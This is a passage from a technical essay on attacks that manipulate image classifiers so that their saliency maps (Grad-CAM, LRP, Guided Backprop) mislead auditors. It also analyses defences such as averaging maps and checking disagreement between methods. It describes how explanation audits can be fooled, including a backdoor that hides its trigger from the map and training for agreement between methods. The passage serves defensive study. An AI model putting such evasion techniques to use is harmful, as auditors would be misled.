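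The dot product is largest when $y$ points along $b-a$, so the map that comes closest to the ceiling ranks pixels by how much higher they score in class 2's map than in class 1's. This is different from swapping one class's map for the other's. With $r=0.95$, its correlation is 0.16 with class 2's map, which it should match, and −0.16 with class 1's, which it should no longer resemble. When $r$ lies between 0.5 and 0.875, a faithful copy of class 2's map would fail, so a map can pass only by overshooting in this way.

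Dividing the score by $1-r$ would make it fairer, because an unchanged map would always get −1 and a perfect swap always 1. The division becomes unstable when $r$ is close to 1, but those images have hardly anything to swap and should be counted separately, not as successful resistance.

For z-plus LRP, $r$ is probably high, because its maps for different classes look so similar. But Sixt and colleagues measured structural similarity, which can disagree with rank correlation. If a large part of a map is almost uniform, tiny differences can reorder thousands of pixels and lower the rank correlation without visibly changing the map. So anyone applying the swap score to these methods has to measure $r$ first.

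### What the swap results rule out

When Heo and colleagues manipulated models to swap the Grad-CAM maps of two classes, the LRP maps barely changed. On VGG19, however, the LRP maps did swap when LRP was the target. That could not have happened if the maps did not depend on the class, so insensitivity to the class does not seem to explain why LRP resisted the manipulation aimed at Grad-CAM.

The ceiling gives a sharper version of this argument. A map can pass the threshold only if $r$ is at most 0.875, so each successful swap reveals something about the original maps. Pixel-level LRP passed on 97 per cent of the 200 test pictures for the elephant, so $r$ was at most 0.875 on at least 194 of them. The attack on Grad-CAM started from the same pretrained VGG19 and used the same kind of composite, so its LRP maps had just as much room to swap. They stayed put for another reason. (Only the firetruck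 maps really test this, because the attack on VGG19's Grad-CAM maps for the elephant failed on Grad-CAM itself.)

This is probably because the attack changed something that Grad-CAM uses and LRP does not, such as the gradients in inactive cells. LRP's stability would then come from the attack's choice of target. It would not be robustness, since LRP was fooled as soon as it became the target, and it would not be insensitivity to the class either.

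The composite rules that Heo and colleagues used fit this reading, because the epsilon rule in the dense layers preserves information about the class. The swapped elephant map on VGG19 contained both positive and negative relevance, which a pure z-plus rule cannot produce.

Insensitivity may partly explain why the attack on LRP succeeded less often at the pixels than in the late layers on ResNet50, a pattern not seen on VGG19. Composite LRP converges across the whole picture only in the ResNet. This convergence would shrink the difference between the classes from the late layers to the pixels, leaving less for the attack to swap. But the networks differ in other ways too, and without the values of $r$ this explanation remains a guess.

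Even there, the ceiling doesn't fully explain the result. Late-layer LRP's success rate of 34.0 per cent for the elephant means that a swap was possible on at least 68 pictures, yet the attack on Grad-CAM produced none. On DenseNet121, even the direct attack on LRP scored zero. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the method is robust or insensitive, or whether no map could have reached the score needed for success, although the partial swaps in some example maps are evidence against complete insensitivity.

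### Stability and dependence on the weights

Heo and colleagues want stability under model manipulation to be a standard requirement for attribution methods. The weight-randomisation test seems to require the opposite, that maps change when the weights do. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on measures for explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups, which include both requirements. They place resilience to adversarial model changes under continuity, the principle that explanations should be similar when what they explain is similar, and the randomisation test under fidelity, the principle that an explanation should reflect the model's true reasoning. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also discusses the two together, as ways explanations respond to changes in a model.

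A method can pass either test alone and still produce useless maps. One that returned the same map for every network would be perfectly stable under manipulation, and one that returned fresh noise for every network would change completely under randomisation. Heo and colleagues partly recognised this problem, noting that some methods are too stable under randomisation and proposing their criterion to supplement that test. They also pointed out that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test but is easy to fool.

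A saliency map can in principle both resist manipulation and respond to randomisation, because the two change the weights in different ways. Manipulation leaves the predictions on real data almost the same, while randomisation destroys them. A good map should follow what the network relies on, so it should stay stable under manipulation and change under randomisation. However, a small loss of accuracy isn't quite enough to show that the map should stay the same, because the network may have come to rely on other evidence.

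Most methods tested so far fail to respond to randomised weights, fail to resist manipulation, or both. Grad-CAM responds to randomisation but can be manipulated. Z-plus LRP hardly changes when the higher layers are randomised, and it can be manipulated too. Anders and colleagues' projected gradient is a better candidate for meeting both demands. It resisted manipulation better than the ordinary gradient, and random weights should normally change it because it depends only on how the network behaves on real data. A randomisation test would check this.

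Invariance is easily mistaken for robustness. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), for example, introduces an attribution method and presents its near-invariance under manipulation as an advantage. The manipulation added a term to the training objective that pushed the input gradients towards a patch in the top left corner, without reducing accuracy. It also made SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps uninterpretable, although it targeted neither. The new method's maps hardly changed, and they still did well when the experimenters perturbed pixels in the order of their scores. This test is a useful safeguard because a map unrelated to the network's evidence would do badly. But Guided Backprop also did well in a comparable test by Binder and colleagues, even though it depends only weakly on the higher layers, so a good result doesn't rule out insensitivity.

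An attacker can also benefit from a map that never changes. In one attack in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, a trigger in the picture changes the predicted class while the map stays as it was in the original network, so the map doesn't reveal the attack. The attacker has to train the network to keep the map unchanged. Much of that training would be unnecessary with a class-insensitive method, because the map for the false class would already look like the map for the true one. The trigger might still show up in the map, since its sharp edges affected some maps even in the unmodified network.

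### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the experiments above manipulated the higher and lower layers separately. The following design would do so, and it needs only the existing fine-tuning methods:

1. Cut a network such as VGG19 at its last convolutional layer. For each target method, fine-tune one copy with the lower layers frozen, another with the higher layers frozen and a third with all layers free.
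2. Give every copy two tasks, to swap the maps of two classes and to move all maps to the border. Use photographs that contain both classes, and record the correlation $r$ between the original maps.
3. Compare the copies at the same change in predicted probabilities. Otherwise, one set of layers might appear more resistant merely because its copy had a weaker penalty.
4. For each method, replace the same layers with random weights and measure the change in the map in the same way. Also fine-tune a copy without any penalty to find out how far ordinary training moves the maps.
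5. Remove pixels from the manipulated networks in the order of the old and new maps, to check whether the networks still rely on the same evidence.

The randomisation control makes the result of fine-tuning the higher layers interpretable. If a method's map changes when those layers are randomised but not when they are fine-tuned in a determined attempt to manipulate it, that is some evidence that the method is robust. If neither changes the map, insensitivity is the simpler explanation. The table gives the outcomes that the arguments above predict for VGG19.

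| Method | Random higher layers | Swap through higher layers | Border through higher layers | Border through lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Large change | Succeeds | Succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| LRP composite | Regions change in brightness | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| LRP z-plus | Little change | Almost nothing to swap | Possible, for all classes at once | Succeeds |
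| Guided Backprop | Little change | Almost nothing to swap | Uncertain | Probably succeeds |

If manipulating only the higher layers clearly swapped the z-plus or Guided Backprop maps, that would refute the insensitivity explanation for that method. The explanation would also be refuted if manipulating the lower layers failed to change the method's maps even though randomizing those layers' weights did change them, because insensitivity to the higher layers would not explain that resistance.

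## Using several methods to check one another

A manipulation that fools one attribution method often leaves others unaffected, which suggests two defences. An auditor can average several maps, hoping that the unaffected ones outweigh the false one, or compare the maps and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

### Averaging the maps

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, proposed an average. They rescale each method's map $E_j$ so that its scores sum to one, then take the plain mean of the $J$ maps:

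$$\bar E=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}E_j$$

The rescaling stops a method with large scores from dominating, but it can go wrong for maps that contain negative scores. The doctored gradient in the bank example, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), sums to −599, so dividing by the sum would reverse every sign. The fairness metric in *MESD* (2026) also averages explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, but keeps their signs by dividing each explanation by the sum of its absolute scores.

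Rieger and Hansen introduce their defence with the example of a developer who alters a model to hide the features it uses, but their experiments alter the images and not the model's weights. The attacker has full knowledge of the network and uses the method of Dombrowski and colleagues, perturbing a picture until its saliency map resembles another picture's. The tests used 100 ImageNet images and VGG16. Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps from the plain gradient, Guided Backprop and LRP. They tested Integrated Gradients only for comparison, because it takes about thirty times as much computation, and left out Grad-CAM because they wanted methods already known to be vulnerable.

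When the attacker targeted Guided Backprop and the defender used LRP, the attack transferred poorly. In a harder test, the attacker knew the three methods and targeted their average. The table gives the rise in correlation with the attacker's target map, the rise in overlap between the top 10 per cent of pixels, and the mean squared change to the image.

| Map attacked | Rise in correlation | Rise in overlap | Change to the image |
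|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

Rieger and Hansen conclude that averaging makes the explanation robust even against an attacker with this knowledge. The average resisted better than any single method, but a rise of 0.54 in correlation is still a large change. The attack on the average also altered the image least, about half as much as the attack on the gradient. Rieger and Hansen count this in favour of their defence, but it could also mean that the attack, which ran for 1,500 steps, had not changed the image as much as it could have. Allowing every attack the same amount of visible change would settle which reading is right.

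They also tried to erase all relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the picture. The averaged map kept 14 per cent of its relevance there, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for the single methods. But the square's share of that map's relevance still fell from 37 to 5 per cent, so a viewer would probably overlook it.

None of this is direct evidence about networks with manipulated weights. Rieger and Hansen exclude that kind of manipulation as less realistic, and write that attacks like Heo and colleagues' generalise to all the methods considered. The transfer rates contradict this, since the attack on ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps swapped none of its LRP maps. Averaging might therefore help against some manipulated networks, but Rieger and Hansen's experiments don't measure how much.

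### What an average can guarantee

The theoretical argument for averaging applies to weights and inputs alike. Let $E^*$ be the true map, supposing that one exists. Then

$$\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-E^*\rVert^2=\lVert\bar E-E^*\rVert^2+\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2$$

The last term measures how much the methods disagree and is never negative, so the squared error of the average is at most the mean squared error of the methods. The average can still have a larger error than the best method.

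The identity also holds when $E^*$ is replaced by any other map, including the manipulator's target. The average is therefore also at least as close to the target as the methods are on average. It is closer to $E^*$ than to the target only if most of the maps were near $E^*$ to begin with.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this identity for weighted averages in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They choose the weights for each image separately, for example to minimise the error from using the map's scores to predict how blurring random pixels changes the output. On DenseNet121, this error was 2.39 for the optimised average, 2.60 for SmoothGrad (the best single method) and 2.66 for the plain mean of seven methods.

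Weights chosen in this way might suit an auditor better than equal ones. A map that highlights the wrong pixels should predict the changes badly and receive little weight, as long as the manipulated network behaves normally on partly blurred images. This is an inference, because Decker and colleagues measured robustness to noise in the input, not to changes in the network's weights. They warn that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the average. LIME and SHAP, for instance, share the weakness of relying on artificial inputs.

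The evidence is mixed on whether an average of several attribution methods can be more robust than every method in it. In Rieger and Hansen's experiments, the average was more robust. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), which measured robustness to non-adversarial input changes, found that an aggregate's robustness behaved like an average of the individual methods' robustness and stayed within their range.

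### An average with one insensitive map

An average can also look robust because one of its maps hardly depends on the class. For example, a photograph of an elephant and a firetruck is divided into three regions. Methods A and B give maps that depend on the class, but method C is insensitive and gives the same map for both classes. A manipulation swaps A's maps for the two classes and leaves those of B and C unchanged. The invented numbers below give each region's share of the map for "elephant".

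| Map for "elephant" | Elephant | Firetruck | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, after | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Mean of A and B, before | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Mean of A and B, after | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean of all three, before | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mean of all three, after | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Including C makes the average change less under the manipulation. The cosine similarity between the averages before and after the manipulation rises from 0.77 to 0.88, and the elephant's share falls by 0.23 instead of 0.35. But after the manipulation, the firetruck ranks first with or without C. C gives the two objects equal scores, so including it shrinks the gap between them by a third without changing their order.

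If C happened to give the most weight to the elephant, say with (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the average would still rank the elephant first after the manipulation, at 0.47 to 0.43, and the defence would seem to have worked. However, C would also push the averaged map for "firetruck" towards the elephant. If B's map for that class were (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the average would give the elephant 0.53 and the firetruck 0.37. Explaining both classes exposes this problem, but a photograph with only one object would hide it, because an insensitive map usually highlights that object anyway.

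This may matter for the average that Rieger and Hansen tested. They don't state which LRP rule they used, but they took most of their attack settings from Dombrowski and colleagues, who used the z-plus rule. If Rieger and Hansen also used that rule, two of their three maps hardly depended on the higher layers.

Choosing each method's weight to make the combined map steadier could make the problem worse. Decker and colleagues measured how much maps changed when they added a little noise to the image. Guided Backprop was the steadiest single method on VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18. On VGG16 its average change was 0.515, compared with 0.994 for the plain gradient. An optimiser that rewards only steadiness could therefore favour Guided Backprop, even though its maps contain little information about the class decision.

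### Manipulation aimed at several methods

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger found in 2023 that manipulation did not usually carry over between families of methods, but that a manipulation aimed at several methods together misled them all. Noppel repeats these results and the conclusion in his 2026 dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*. He specifies that the only substantial transfer was between two methods based on class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM.

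Noppel still thinks a set of methods protects better than a single one. He also suggests choosing the method or its settings at random, because a manipulator then can't know what the auditor will use and probably can't prepare for every possibility. His work on manipulated networks covers only one of the three methods that Rieger and Hansen averaged, the plain gradient, so it doesn't directly test their combination. He knows of no in-depth work on detecting networks with manipulated explanations.

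### When the maps disagree

Explanation methods often disagree even on networks that nobody has manipulated. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

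They also found that, on an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across all pixels was 0.001. Other pairs of gradient-based methods had similarly low correlations. These maps already differ so much that a pixel-by-pixel comparison would not detect a manipulation. LIME and SHAP, which scored larger regions of the picture, had a correlation of 0.90 on the same network. Region size may not explain the whole difference, because the two comparisons involve different methods, but adding up pixel scores over regions before comparing maps would be sensible.

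A high agreement score can be equally uninformative. Krishna and colleagues compared pairs of methods on a network that predicts reoffending from seven features, and scored each pair by the share of top five features the two methods had in common. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so this score cannot fall below 60 per cent, and random lists would average 71 per cent.

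An auditor therefore needs to know how often the same methods disagree on unmanipulated networks. Suppose that one network in ten is manipulated, and that two methods disagree on 90 per cent of the networks where the manipulator targeted only one method. The table shows the probability that a network is manipulated, given the result of comparing its maps. In the last row, half of the manipulators target both methods, and the methods disagree on those manipulators' networks only as often as on unmanipulated ones. All the rates are invented.

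| Honest networks with disagreement | Methods targeted | Manipulated, if the maps disagree | Manipulated, if the maps agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | One | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | One | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | One or both, equally often | 36% | 6% |

Disagreement raises the probability of manipulation from 10 to only 11 per cent with the first baseline, but to 50 per cent with the second. To estimate the baseline, an auditor could run the methods on trusted networks with the same architecture and task, using the same images and measure of similarity. Public networks would be suitable for an ImageNet classifier. This would be much harder for a regulator examining a company's own income model without its training data.

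Even unusual disagreement doesn't identify the false map, and a majority vote can choose the wrong one. Heo and colleagues aimed location fooling at LRP on ResNet50, and their success rates imply that the late-layer LRP and gradient maps both showed the frame on at least 64.3 per cent of the images. On those images, a majority vote among the three methods would have favoured the frame even if the Grad-CAM map did not show it. The pixel-removal test is a better way to settle a conflict.

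### When the maps agree

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. In the tabular experiments by Krishna and colleagues, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The other pairings of these four methods disagreed strongly. Only the two matching pairs have formulas that coincide on a linear model, so they may agree more because of this mathematical overlap than because of the evidence behind the prediction. The overlap is most extreme between gradient times input and epsilon-rule LRP.

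Guided Backprop and z-plus LRP could agree simply because neither depends much on the class being explained. An auditor can check this by using both methods to explain a second class that is also in the picture and seeing whether the maps change.

Methods with different formulas can also give the same wrong result, as Grad-CAM and LRP did when Heo and colleagues swapped VGG19's elephant and firetruck maps. Adding SmoothGrad to the comparison would probably have made the manipulation harder to achieve without hurting accuracy, because VGG19 lost a lot of accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked fooled.

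Developers can also train a network so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how to control the amount of disagreement during training. Its purpose is to spare users conflicting explanations. But if regulators treated agreement as a sign of honesty, developers would have a reason to train for it, whether or not the resulting maps were correct.
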